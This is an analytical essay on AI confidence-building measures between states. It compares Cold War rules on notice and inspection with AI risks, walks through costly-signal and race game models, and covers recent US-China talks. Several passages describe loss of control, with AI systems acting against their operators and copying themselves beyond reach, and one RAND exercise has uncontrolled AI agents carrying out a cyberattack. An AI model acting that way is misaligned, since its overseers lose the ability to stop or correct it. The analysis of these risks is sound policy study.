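# What confidence-building measures on AI would have to reassure states about

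## How confidence-building measures worked against surprise attack, and why AI changes the task

Confidence-building measures are steps by which rival states make their conduct more predictable to one another without accepting limits on their forces or technology. The standard example is advance notice of a military exercise. States had taken such steps for centuries, but diplomats began using the term only during the Cold War, and the early measures dealt mainly with the danger of surprise attack, as Puscas recounts in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Researchers, companies and diplomats have recently proposed similar measures for artificial intelligence (AI).

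All of these measures are meant to reassure, which means making a rival government think it less likely that one's own conduct, deliberate or careless, will harm it. This is hard even between governments that want no war, because of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. To a neighbour, an army practising to defend a border looks much like one practising to cross it. The neighbour calls up reserves as a precaution, the first army's generals take the call-up as preparation for an attack, and the two governments can arm themselves into a crisis though neither planned to attack. They can avoid this if each learns to tell a harmless exercise from a dangerous one, or if each gets enough warning to survive a wrong guess, and negotiators in Europe worked on both.

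### The Helsinki and Stockholm rules

The first agreed set of confidence-building measures came out of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which brought together the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania. The CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act*, signed by 35 states on 1 August 1975, described the danger as misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities about which states lacked "clear and timely information". To reduce that danger, a state planning a manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops in Europe would notify all the others at least 21 days ahead. It would give the manoeuvre's purpose, the countries taking part, the type and number of forces, the area and the likely dates.

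The other measures were weak, and the whole arrangement was voluntary. Hosts chose whether to invite foreign observers, how many to admit and on what conditions. States also chose whether to announce smaller manoeuvres and troop movements. The Soviet Union was expected to give notice only of activity within 250 kilometres of its European borders, and no state had a right to inspect on site. An American paper on the talks, held at the Ford Library, calls the two main measures, notice and observers, "modest but significant" and reports that the smaller European countries had urged them.

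Eleven years later the same group of states replaced most of that discretion with rules. The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, and for eighteen months the Soviet Union and its allies argued for general declarations while NATO argued for concrete measures. According to the short history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), a substantive result looked possible only in late summer 1986, when Moscow showed it was willing to accept on-site inspection. The last dispute was over numbers, and the Los Angeles Times reported in *Europe Security Pact Approved* that NATO settled for a higher threshold than it had wanted, though its military advisers did not expect the compromise to make much difference.

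| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvres subject to notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, if organised as a division or at least two brigades or regiments; 3,000 troops for amphibious landings and parachute drops |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Observers | At the host's choice | Host must invite every other state from 17,000 troops (5,000 for landings and drops) |
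| Yearly calendar | None | By 15 November for the next year; no activity above 40,000 troops unless on the calendar, none above 75,000 unless announced two years ahead |
| Inspection | None | On request, from the ground, the air or both |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from the border | Everything west of the Urals |
| Status | Political and voluntary | Politically binding from 1 January 1987 |

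The main novelty was inspection, which the U.S. Department of State describes as carrying "no right of refusal". That is accurate only within a quota, because no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. Within the quota, the host had to agree within 24 hours of a request and admit the team within 36, and it could not delay the inspection by disputing the reasons for it. Up to four inspectors could then spend 48 hours in the area they had named, using their own maps, cameras and binoculars. The host could close off military installations and other sensitive points, but it could not declare whole manoeuvre grounds restricted to keep inspectors out.

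### Why notice and observation answered the fear

These rules suited their purpose because a ground invasion of Europe had three features that an attacker could not easily remove. First, it needed massed forces, which are visible. The signatories at Stockholm recognised that "national technical means" (satellites and other surveillance that a state runs for itself) could help to monitor compliance. Second, the forces could be counted in units that meant roughly the same thing to both sides, so negotiators could bargain over 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and know what they gained from each figure. Third, the forces were slow to prepare. Six weeks' notice is useful only if an army needs a good part of that time to assemble, and a day and a half's wait for inspectors is tolerable only if little can change on the ground in the meantime.

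A government planning an attack still had three options. It could announce the build-up as an exercise, which gave its neighbours 42 days to prepare and let each send two observers. It could say nothing, but then a satellite photograph of undeclared tank columns would be strong evidence of a breach, and an inspection team could arrive within two days. Or it could call the build-up an alert exercise, the one category exempt from the 42 days because the troops themselves get no warning. This gap was narrow, because the government still had to give notice when the troops moved and admit observers once the exercise had lasted 72 hours. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, concludes that no state could gather forces, for any purpose, without having to account for them promptly and open them to inspectors, and that this reduced a risk of surprise attack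 that was "remote but still significant".

None of this depended on reading Soviet intentions. An honest government gave up little by complying, while a hostile one gave up surprise, which was the thing it needed. (Consent to inspection therefore also worked as a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would be less willing to take than a state without them.)

It is harder to establish how much the rules achieved than why they should have worked. No war between the blocs followed, but Soviet policy was changing in many other ways after 1986, so the effect of the Stockholm document cannot be isolated. Experience elsewhere is mixed. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, cites the border agreements between China and India. These did not prevent the clashes of 2020 but probably kept the death toll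 down, since both sides generally avoided firearms, as the agreements of 1996 and 2005 required. The report also notes that Chinese and American ships and aircraft have continued to have dangerous encounters despite agreements of 1998 and 2014. It attributes both success and failure to whether the parties have a shared interest, without which there is little to sustain a measure.

### Three fears about AI

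Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government that watches a rival develop it may fear any of three things:

- a race to decisive advantage, in which the rival hurries towards a lead in AI large enough to let it impose its will on others;
- an accident, in which the rival's system malfunctions, or its operators misuse or misread it, and harm crosses the border although nobody intended it;
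- loss of control, in which the rival's system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop.

Fear of a race is about what the rival wants. The other two fears are about whether it is competent, and they differ in whether its operators can still stop the system. Preparations for a surprise attack were visible, countable and slow, and the three fears about AI can be compared with surprise attack on those points.

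An AI race leaves some visible traces, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips and the buildings that house them are hard to hide. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop held by the AI company OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, observe that efforts to detect misuse of AI have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. But an observer can learn much less from a hall of chips than from a field of tanks, since the same machines can answer customers' questions one week and train a military model the next, with no change on the outside. An inspector could count the chips and still not know what a rival had made with them, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware and developers often discover what a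 model can do only by testing it after training. Data centres take a long time to build, but once they are in place, a new training run needs no further build-up, and the owner of a finished model can copy it far faster than an army can move.

Horowitz and Scharre raise a version of this problem for armed forces. As military strength comes to depend more on software, they write, governments may find it harder to judge who is stronger, and miscalculate. But AI could also make military power easier to assess, if it makes intelligence services much better at collecting and analysing information. For frontier AI, better intelligence services would help only if there is information to collect outside the laboratory.

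A more awkward difference, which better surveillance would not fix, is that advance notice of a training run could confirm the fear it was supposed to calm. After a military manoeuvre, the troops go back to barracks, and the neighbour who watched them learns that it was safe. But a successful training run leaves the rival with a more capable model than it had before, even if the rival gave six weeks' notice.

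Accidents fail the test in another way, because nobody plans them and so nobody can give notice of them. Another government may see the harm but not the cause, which is what it needs to know. Shoker and colleagues recall the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 civilians. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the crew kept to the first reading. An outsider who saw only the wreckage could not have told how far the machine, the crew or their orders were to blame. Accidents are also hard to count. The workshop's participants wanted governments and companies to share reports of AI incidents, but could not agree on which model behaviours would qualify. A developer's routines, including how it tests a system before use and who can halt it, do last long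 enough for a rival to examine. Reassurance about accidents therefore depends mostly on information about these routines, and judging their quality is harder than counting tanks.

Loss of control is the AI danger that these measures fit worst. Under the Stockholm rules, a government gave notice of what it knew its own troops were doing, but a government whose developers are losing control of a system may be among the last to understand what is happening. If a program can copy itself to other machines, there is no stable unit to count. There is also no reason to expect a preparation period longer than the 36 hours within which European inspectors could reach a suspicious area. The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres by warships, are closer Cold War precedents because they dealt with dangers nobody had planned. Incident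 channels, standing lines by which governments alert each other to serious AI incidents, follow these precedents and take little from Helsinki.

When outsiders cannot see an activity, confidence-building has to rely on states' own reports, as it does in some other fields. Puscas's 2024 report draws on UNIDIR specialists in biological weapons, cyber operations and outer space, and the biological case is discouraging. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to submit yearly forms about relevant activities, but submissions have been few and inconsistent, partly because states lack trained staff and more often because they lack the will. Some states report no major change while their biotechnology industry advances rapidly. Others unintentionally submit wrong information because they ran short of time or two agencies failed to coordinate. Both kinds of error can create the doubt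 that the forms are meant to remove. In 1987 a government could check a notice of manoeuvres against a photograph, but governments have no comparable way to check a rival's statement about its AI models unless someone designs one.

AI also changes who holds the information. Stockholm bound governments, which commanded the troops. But most developers of large general-purpose models are not governments, as Shoker and colleagues stress, so a state that wants to reassure its rival may first have to find out what its own companies are doing.

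### The early proposals for AI

The first lists of confidence-building measures for AI came from people worried about its use by armed forces. Horowitz and Scharre thought concern about an "AI arms race" was overblown because military spending on AI was still modest in 2021 and adoption looked like the routine uptake of computers in earlier decades. They worried instead about a war that nobody intended. They offered a list of options for discussion without endorsing each one. It included talks between academics and between militaries, a code of conduct, published procedures and common standards for testing military AI, joint civilian research on AI safety, and an agreement by nuclear powers to keep humans in control of every launch decision.

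For drones and other autonomous craft, they proposed an agreement on incidents modelled on the 1972 naval accord, along with visible markings and areas closed to such craft. Some of the logic of earlier measures still applies here, because a rival can watch what a drone does and tell whether it follows agreed rules of the road, even without seeing its code. Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of China's People's Liberation Army had also called, in February 2020, for Chinese–American measures that covered military AI, citing the same naval precedent.

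Horowitz and Scharre apply the security dilemma to testing. A military that believes its rival is about to field a new system may cut short its own trials to avoid falling behind. If the rival reasons the same way, both end up with weapons that neither trusts. The proposals on testing are meant to slow this down by letting each side see that the other is still testing carefully. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that a country that learns to test better will also field more effective weapons, so anyone who shares testing methods has to decide whether a rival is more dangerous with unreliable AI or with reliable AI. I find no general answer in their report, and there may not be one.

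An earlier paper by Puscas (2022), also titled *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, set out UNIDIR's project on the subject, which at that stage covered only military uses. Her examples are failures in the field, such as a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace at a tense moment or an image classifier that mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles. She noted that such measures do not address the root causes of conflict and need not limit a country's development of AI.

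The 2023 workshop moved the discussion from weapons to foundation models, which are trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face took part with academics and think-tank researchers. Shoker and colleagues list the resulting measures: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published documents on what a model can do and where it fails, marks that identify AI-generated content, joint exercises in attacking models to find their weaknesses, table-top crisis exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. Companies could carry out many of these themselves. The participants concentrated on human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons, and escalation through misperception, and Shoker and colleagues left cyber risks for a separate forum. They also noted that outsiders have trouble verifying published model documents and that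 adversaries may have reasons to overstate or understate what their models can do.

UNIDIR followed in October 2023 with a catalogue of risks. Puscas's 2024 report summarises them as risks of the technology itself (safety, cybersecurity and human-machine interaction) and risks to global security (miscalculation, escalation and proliferation). The 2024 report was no longer restricted to military uses, and its suggestions include national AI strategies, common safety definitions, legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, talks between militaries on doctrine, and a United Nations expert group on AI. Diplomats who discussed the list with UNIDIR in May 2024 liked the flexibility of confidence-building measures, and some raised the possibility of a mechanism for signalling unexpected system behaviour.

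These proposals focus mostly on military accidents and unintended escalation. They address loss of control only in a narrow, battlefield form, as when Horowitz and Scharre discuss drones that commanders cannot recall after the radio link fails and combat that moves too fast for people to manage. The race to decisive advantage receives the least attention. Horowitz and Scharre set it aside based on the evidence available in 2021, Puscas wanted to move the conversation from arms-race language towards shared interests, and the 2023 workshop did not include it among the harms it chose to concentrate on. Puscas's 2024 report lists "Build confidence about what exactly?" among the questions that states should settle first. The answer affects even the most modest measure proposed, publishing testing procedures. This may calm a government that fears a rival's drone will malfunction, but it would do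 little to reassure a government that fears domination, because it shows only that the drone is likely to work.

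## Finding out whether a rival fears intent or incompetence

A government that wants to reassure a rival first has to find out what the rival fears, because evidence that calms one fear about AI can leave another unchanged or make it worse. A rival that fears a race needs intent-based reassurance, which is evidence that the state does not mean to harm or dominate it. If the rival fears accidents or loss of control, it needs competence-based reassurance, which is evidence that the state and its developers can prevent accidents and keep their systems under control.

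| Fear | Question the rival asks | Evidence that would answer it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to decisive advantage | Does this government want a lead that it could use to dominate us? | What its largest stocks of chips are doing; what its armed forces want from AI; whether it accepts checks that would slow a race | Political leaders and defence ministries for the plans; AI companies and data-centre operators for the use of chips |
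| Accident | Will its systems malfunction, or its operators misuse them, in a way that harms us? | Test results; the record of past incidents; whether staff follow their own procedures | Developers, the armed forces and other users; outside evaluators, if they had access |
| Loss of control | Would its developers notice a system acting against them, and could they stop it? | Tests designed to provoke such behaviour; shutdown drills; past failures of containment | Developers, and for some questions nobody, because a good test does not exist yet |

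Little of this evidence is visible from abroad. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025), Miles Brundage doubts that outward signs alone would show whether chips serve civilian or military purposes. Companies hold much of the evidence, and a rival may not distinguish them from their government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a study of Chinese military researchers who treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

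A government can start by looking at what the rival's officials ask about. Those who fear domination will ask where the chips are going and what the armed forces are buying, while those who fear an accident will ask how developers test their models and whom to call when one fails. These questions can mislead, because officials may hide a fear of being overtaken, since admitting it weakens their bargaining position. A defence ministry may also worry about things that a science ministry does not.

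Some events would raise both fears at once. In Robot Insurgency, a crisis exercise that RAND ran four times, participants first faced a massive cyberattack that the American government was struggling to attribute. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A foreign government under suspicion during that week would have had to offer evidence of its intentions and separate evidence of its competence at the same time.

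### How a costly signal changes a rival's belief

Political scientists have a well-developed theory of reassurance about intent. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) modelled when costly signals could help states that mistrust each other. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A concession is risky for the state that makes it. A state that values cooperation may accept that risk for the chance of an agreement, while a state that plans to exploit its rival has less reason to.

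Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a government thinks its rival is as likely to be racing as to be restrained, so its belief that the rival is racing stands at 0.5. The rival then takes a costly step, such as letting foreigners audit part of its computing, which 90% of restrained states and 30% of racing states would take. Out of 200 possible rivals, half of each kind, 90 restrained states and 30 racing ones take the step. Of these 120, a quarter are racing. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

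P(racing | signal) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.25

Suppose the rival merely states that it does not seek dominance. Restrained states would say this 95% of the time and racing states 90% of the time, because either gives up almost nothing by saying it. The belief that the rival is racing falls only to about 0.49. Ten such statements would lower it to 0.37 if each counted as separate evidence, but statements from the same press office hardly do.

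The result depends on how differently the two kinds of state behave and on what the observing government believed beforehand. A government that starts out 90% sure of a race will still put the chance at 75% after seeing the costly step. If the other state could have taken the step and declined, a government that started at 50% will raise its estimate to about 88%. A state that proposes a signal and then withdraws it may therefore end up worse off than if it had never raised the subject.

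Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to make good on them, and it describes four mechanisms:

- tying hands, such as a public commitment to test AI models, which would embarrass a government that broke it;
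- sunk costs, paid at the start, such as large investments in testing facilities;
- instalment costs, paid over time, such as continuing verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centres;
- reducible costs, paid at the start but recoverable depending on what the sender does later, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

An expensive signal is not necessarily informative about intent. A racing state might gladly build the testing facilities, since better testing also gives it better models. If 90% of both racing and restrained states would build them, a rival that put the probability of racing at 0.5 should leave it there. Chip accounting looks more useful, because a state with a secret training programme has something to hide from the accountants and a restrained state does not.

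*Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, by Yoder and Haynes, tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This counts against offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other whatever signals they receive. The evidence is limited, though, because players in a laboratory do not stake their country's survival on reading a signal correctly. An offensive realist would say that those stakes are why states assume the worst.

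AI adds two difficulties, which Patell and Guest call the power shift and type shift problems. Power shift means that a signal sent today has to be evidence of how the sender will behave once it is far stronger. If the prize is large enough, an aggressive state will accept almost any sacrifice now and wait. In the example, if 80% of aggressive states would make the sacrifice instead of 30%, the rival's estimate of the chance that the sender is aggressive falls only to 0.47, rather than 0.25. Type shift means that intentions change, because governments change and because power may alter the people who hold it. If the rival accepts the 0.25 estimate but expects one restrained government in five to turn aggressive before it gains its lead, the chance of facing an aggressive state by then is 0.40.

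### Why good faith is no evidence of competence

A costly signal works because the sender knows its own aims and acts on them. But careless developers usually do not know they are careless, so they and their government will pay for the same audits, make the same promises and accept the same penalties as a careful state. If 90% of careful states and 90% of careless states send the signal, a rival that saw a 50% chance of carelessness beforehand should still see a 50% chance afterwards.

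To distinguish bad intent from incompetence, the rival needs evidence that depends on ability. Suppose it thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 80% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones would pass a test. Of 100 developers of each kind, 80 careful and 20 careless ones would pass, so a pass lowers the probability that the developer is careless from 50% to 20%. A failure raises it to 80%, and this risk is one reason a government may prefer to offer promises.

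The test does this only if the rival can trust how the result was produced. If a developer could make five independent attempts and publish only the best, a careless one would pass about 67% of the time and a careful one almost always, so a pass would lower the rival's belief that the developer is careless only to 0.40. To judge a costly signal of intent, the rival mainly needs to see that the sender gave something up, but to judge a test it also needs to know who chose the questions and how many attempts went unreported.

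Intent and competence are not entirely separate. Brundage argues that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. In that case, convincing evidence that a state is not racing is also some reason to think it is careful. If 70% of racing states and 30% of restrained ones were careless, the step that lowered the belief in racing from 0.5 to 0.25 would lower the belief in carelessness from 0.5 to 0.4. That gain is less than half the size of the gain on intent, and it disappears if the developers are careless for some other reason, such as inexperience. Evidence that a state is careful may not reassure rivals about its intent at all, since a state set on dominance could employ very careful engineers.

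### Whether the fear of decisive advantage is well founded

If AI could not give any state a decisive advantage, a government might hope to dispel the fear by argument and send fewer signals. The political scientist James Fearon makes that argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but Fearon uses the term for anything from current models to systems far beyond human ability.

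Fearon starts from the fact that a nuclear-armed state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet it can deter an invasion without a powerful ally. Great wealth from AGI would not help another country conquer such a state. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

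The owner of AGI could escape this condition only with a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads before any could be used. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed, nobody could rehearse the whole operation, and the enemy could keep adding decoys. A cyberattack would probably disable the enemy's command systems only temporarily, and the enemy could isolate them from outside networks more strictly than it does now.

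A missile shield would face decoys and missiles that change course at random. Even a perfect shield would not stop other means of retaliation, including small nuclear devices smuggled into the attacker's cities in advance. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defence already seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences cannot stop.

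He concedes that AGI might improve the odds of a first strike against current nuclear forces, and that restoring those forces would bring its own costs and dangers. An early owner of AGI might also seize territory that its opponent did not regard as vital, and he thinks better targeting could help China in the opening stages of an attack on Taiwan. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security as independent agents. His argument therefore doesn't address a government's fears about loss of control, even if that government accepts everything he says about nuclear deterrence, and it offers little reassurance of any kind to a government without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally.

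Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the opposing view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that AI could produce superweapons and military dominance. They write that the sole owner of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as "the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". The analogy leaves out the ability to destroy a rival's cities, which Fearon's argument relies on and the Aztecs lacked. Patell and Guest are more cautious. They describe possible advantages in new weapons, cyberattack and political influence, but add that a decisive advantage would require its owner to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. They call it "not at all clear" that this is possible.

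In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr disputes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's assumption that superintelligence will arrive suddenly. He expects it to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with many of its benefits taking years to become usable. In that case, no single moment would offer absolute dominance. This forecast is plausible but uncertain, and Mazarr acknowledges that a single profound threshold would change his conclusion.

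Fearon is more convincing than his opponents about conquest between well-armed nuclear powers. He is less convincing about timing, because many of his countermeasures take years to build and he cannot know how long the defender would have. Neither side can settle the dispute by experiment, and a worried government will notice that too.

A correct argument may not be enough to reassure a rival. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends less on how close AGI is, or on what it can do, than on what leaders believe about both. All three strategies he describes for averting attacks on AI programmes, including reassurance, have to influence those beliefs. A government that trusts Fearon's reasoning cannot reassure a frightened rival just by repeating it, because a racing state would also tell its rival that the rival's deterrent was safe. The rival's leaders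 will find the argument more convincing if their own nuclear planners reach it independently.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

The best available evidence of how beliefs about AGI turn into advice comes from Two Moonshots, a RAND simulation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. The exercise is part of a larger series in which, according to Girven, policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spend two hours working through a crisis. Participants play senior American officials, a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and together they settle on a recommendation to the President.

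The exercise has two turns. In the first, participants learn from American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support after crossing a performance threshold that it claims is AGI. In both turns, officials face a technical claim that they cannot readily check. China's timetable implies that AGI is achievable within a year, and the company has an interest in being believed.

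The advice depended heavily on what participants took AGI to be. Their definition shaped how much time they thought was left to respond. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting lead wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views of that lead also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American developers but make the military relationship with China less stable.

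Participants also differed in which danger they put first. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing. This is the distinction between intent and competence in practice, since both groups had the same intelligence report, but one looked for a way to win and the other for a way to cooperate.

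A promise not to build AGI could fail to reassure a rival even if it were true and the rival believed it. The rival's officials may be relieved if they use the term for a machine that improves itself without human help, but if they use it for any system that could transform a military, they may think the promise doesn't cover the models that worry them. The term is unsettled in Washington too. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports that participants at a meeting that included Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous systems could threaten global stability, but treated AGI itself as a contested concept. A pledge that named specific capabilities would leave less room for this misunderstanding.

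Two Moonshots has limits as evidence. It focused on American officials' concerns and told participants at the outset that China was racing, so it cannot show how they would have come to believe that. It was run only six times, and Predd and colleagues describe tendencies in the discussion without reporting how many participants showed them. It also does not show how Chinese officials would respond to an American programme of the same kind.

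### What Washington and Beijing appear to fear

American officials have voiced fears of both intent and incompetence. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November 2026 that a new dialogue with China on "super intelligence" (the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not for AI beyond human ability) was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Two measures reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) address incompetence: Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models, and they had agreed to alert each other to serious incidents.

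Ten days later, after President Trump had met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent sounded more worried about Chinese strength. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

Trump's remarks are harder to interpret. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen calling the technology "almost completely good" and saying "we have to watch it". He later told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When asked what these would involve, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

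The clearest public statement from the Chinese side is about control. According to the state news agency Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". Taken at face value, this is a fear of incompetence, and Xi presents it as one that both countries share.

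Evidence about what Chinese officials think in private is mostly indirect. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching and expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He adds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. If he is right, neither government currently fears decisive advantage as much as the theorists do. But he covers both countries in a few sentences and does not name the reports.

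Other American analysts differ on how Beijing views AGI. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2025), a Washington think tank, identified two state-backed Chinese institutes that openly aim for AGI, although an institute's ambition is weak evidence of what leaders expect or fear. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then apply the technology better, and that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

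Most of this evidence consists of speeches, which deserve the same suspicion as the easily made statement in the Bayesian example. A leader who feared losing control of AI would call for human control, but so would one who feared American dominance and hoped shared rules would slow the Americans down. The understanding in Shenzhen on keeping humans involved in military decisions is only slightly stronger evidence. Bessent described it on television, but VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks.

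Chip policy may be more revealing, because governments give something up to pursue it. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The restrictions sacrifice American sales and fit a government worried about what China could do with more computing power, but they would not make Chinese developers any more careful. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy under licence while it built up its own supply, which could reflect a fear of depending on a rival. However, commercial motives could partly explain both policies, and Bessent is not a neutral source on China's.

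The two governments could get better evidence by asking each other more specific questions. CSET recommends that policymakers include costly signals in table-top exercises and focused dialogues with competitors as well as allies, to clarify each side's assumptions. Chinese officials could, for instance, play a version of Two Moonshots in which the crash programme was American. If they asked mainly for ways to catch up or interfere, that would suggest they feared domination, while questions about who could shut the system down would suggest they doubted American competence.

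## Showing that a state is not racing for decisive advantage

Proof that one state is holding back will slow a race only if its rival would also rather hold back once it feels safe. That depends on how the rival ranks four outcomes. The scores below are invented, and a higher score is better for the state making the choice.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 4 | 0 |
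| This state races | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each state does best if both hold back and worst if it holds back alone. Suppose those outcomes are worth 4 and 0, racing while the other holds back is worth 3, and both racing is worth 2. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is the better choice when p is above 2/3, so reassurance has to raise the rival's confidence past that level. In the earlier example, the foreign audit left the rival 75% confident of restraint, which would be enough here, while a bare statement left it only 51% confident.

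If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 3p + 2, which is more than the 4p from restraint for any p. Both states race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Reassurance cannot help, because a state with perfect proof that the other is holding back would only learn that it can race unopposed. Restraint requires changing the payoffs, for instance by making a secret race less likely to succeed.

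Even in an assurance game, where both states prefer mutual restraint, a state will race if it doubts that its rival will hold back. Each state therefore has to convince the other that it is not racing.

### What the models of the race assume

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask which of these games two countries such as the United States and China are playing. In their first model, two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, which represents misuse, loss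 of control or war.

Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, both restraint and racing are stable, and the game is an assurance problem. To hold back, a country needs confidence of at least (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c that its rival will do the same. With invented values of 100 for A, 40 for B and 0.3 for x, the gain is 12. With c at 24, a country should hold back if it is at least 50% confident in its rival. With c at 18, the requirement rises to two thirds, and with c at 10, no amount of confidence is enough.

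How dangerous leaders think racing is therefore matters as much as how far they trust each other. If a government dismisses the danger, its c is near zero, and no signal from its rival will make it slow down. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same danger and know that they do. Real governments would first have to establish this. The model also assumes that one country racing is enough to create the full danger, so holding back while a rival races doesn't reduce it. If a second racer made disaster more likely, a country might sensibly hold back even while its rival raced, but Abraham and colleagues leave that possibility for later work.

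The second model runs over many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Countries can agree to hold back until one of them is caught racing, after which both race for good. This can sustain restraint even when the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that cheats benefits only if AGI arrives before the other reacts. Suppose the gain is 12 and the loss is 10, ignoring profits from ordinary AI products along the way. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round and the rival notices after one round, cheating brings an expected gain of 1.2 and a loss of 10. If the chance is 50% a round and the rival takes three rounds to notice, the expected gain is 10.5, which exceeds the loss. A rival therefore has to detect a race quickly relative to the pace of progress, but it doesn't have to see everything.

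In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would defeat its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they accept the two premises of the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On these premises, they argue, a rival that sees a threat to its survival may attack the project. Gaining an advantage over every other military would require extremely fast progress, which leaves the least time to develop methods of control. The few people in charge of the system could also overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

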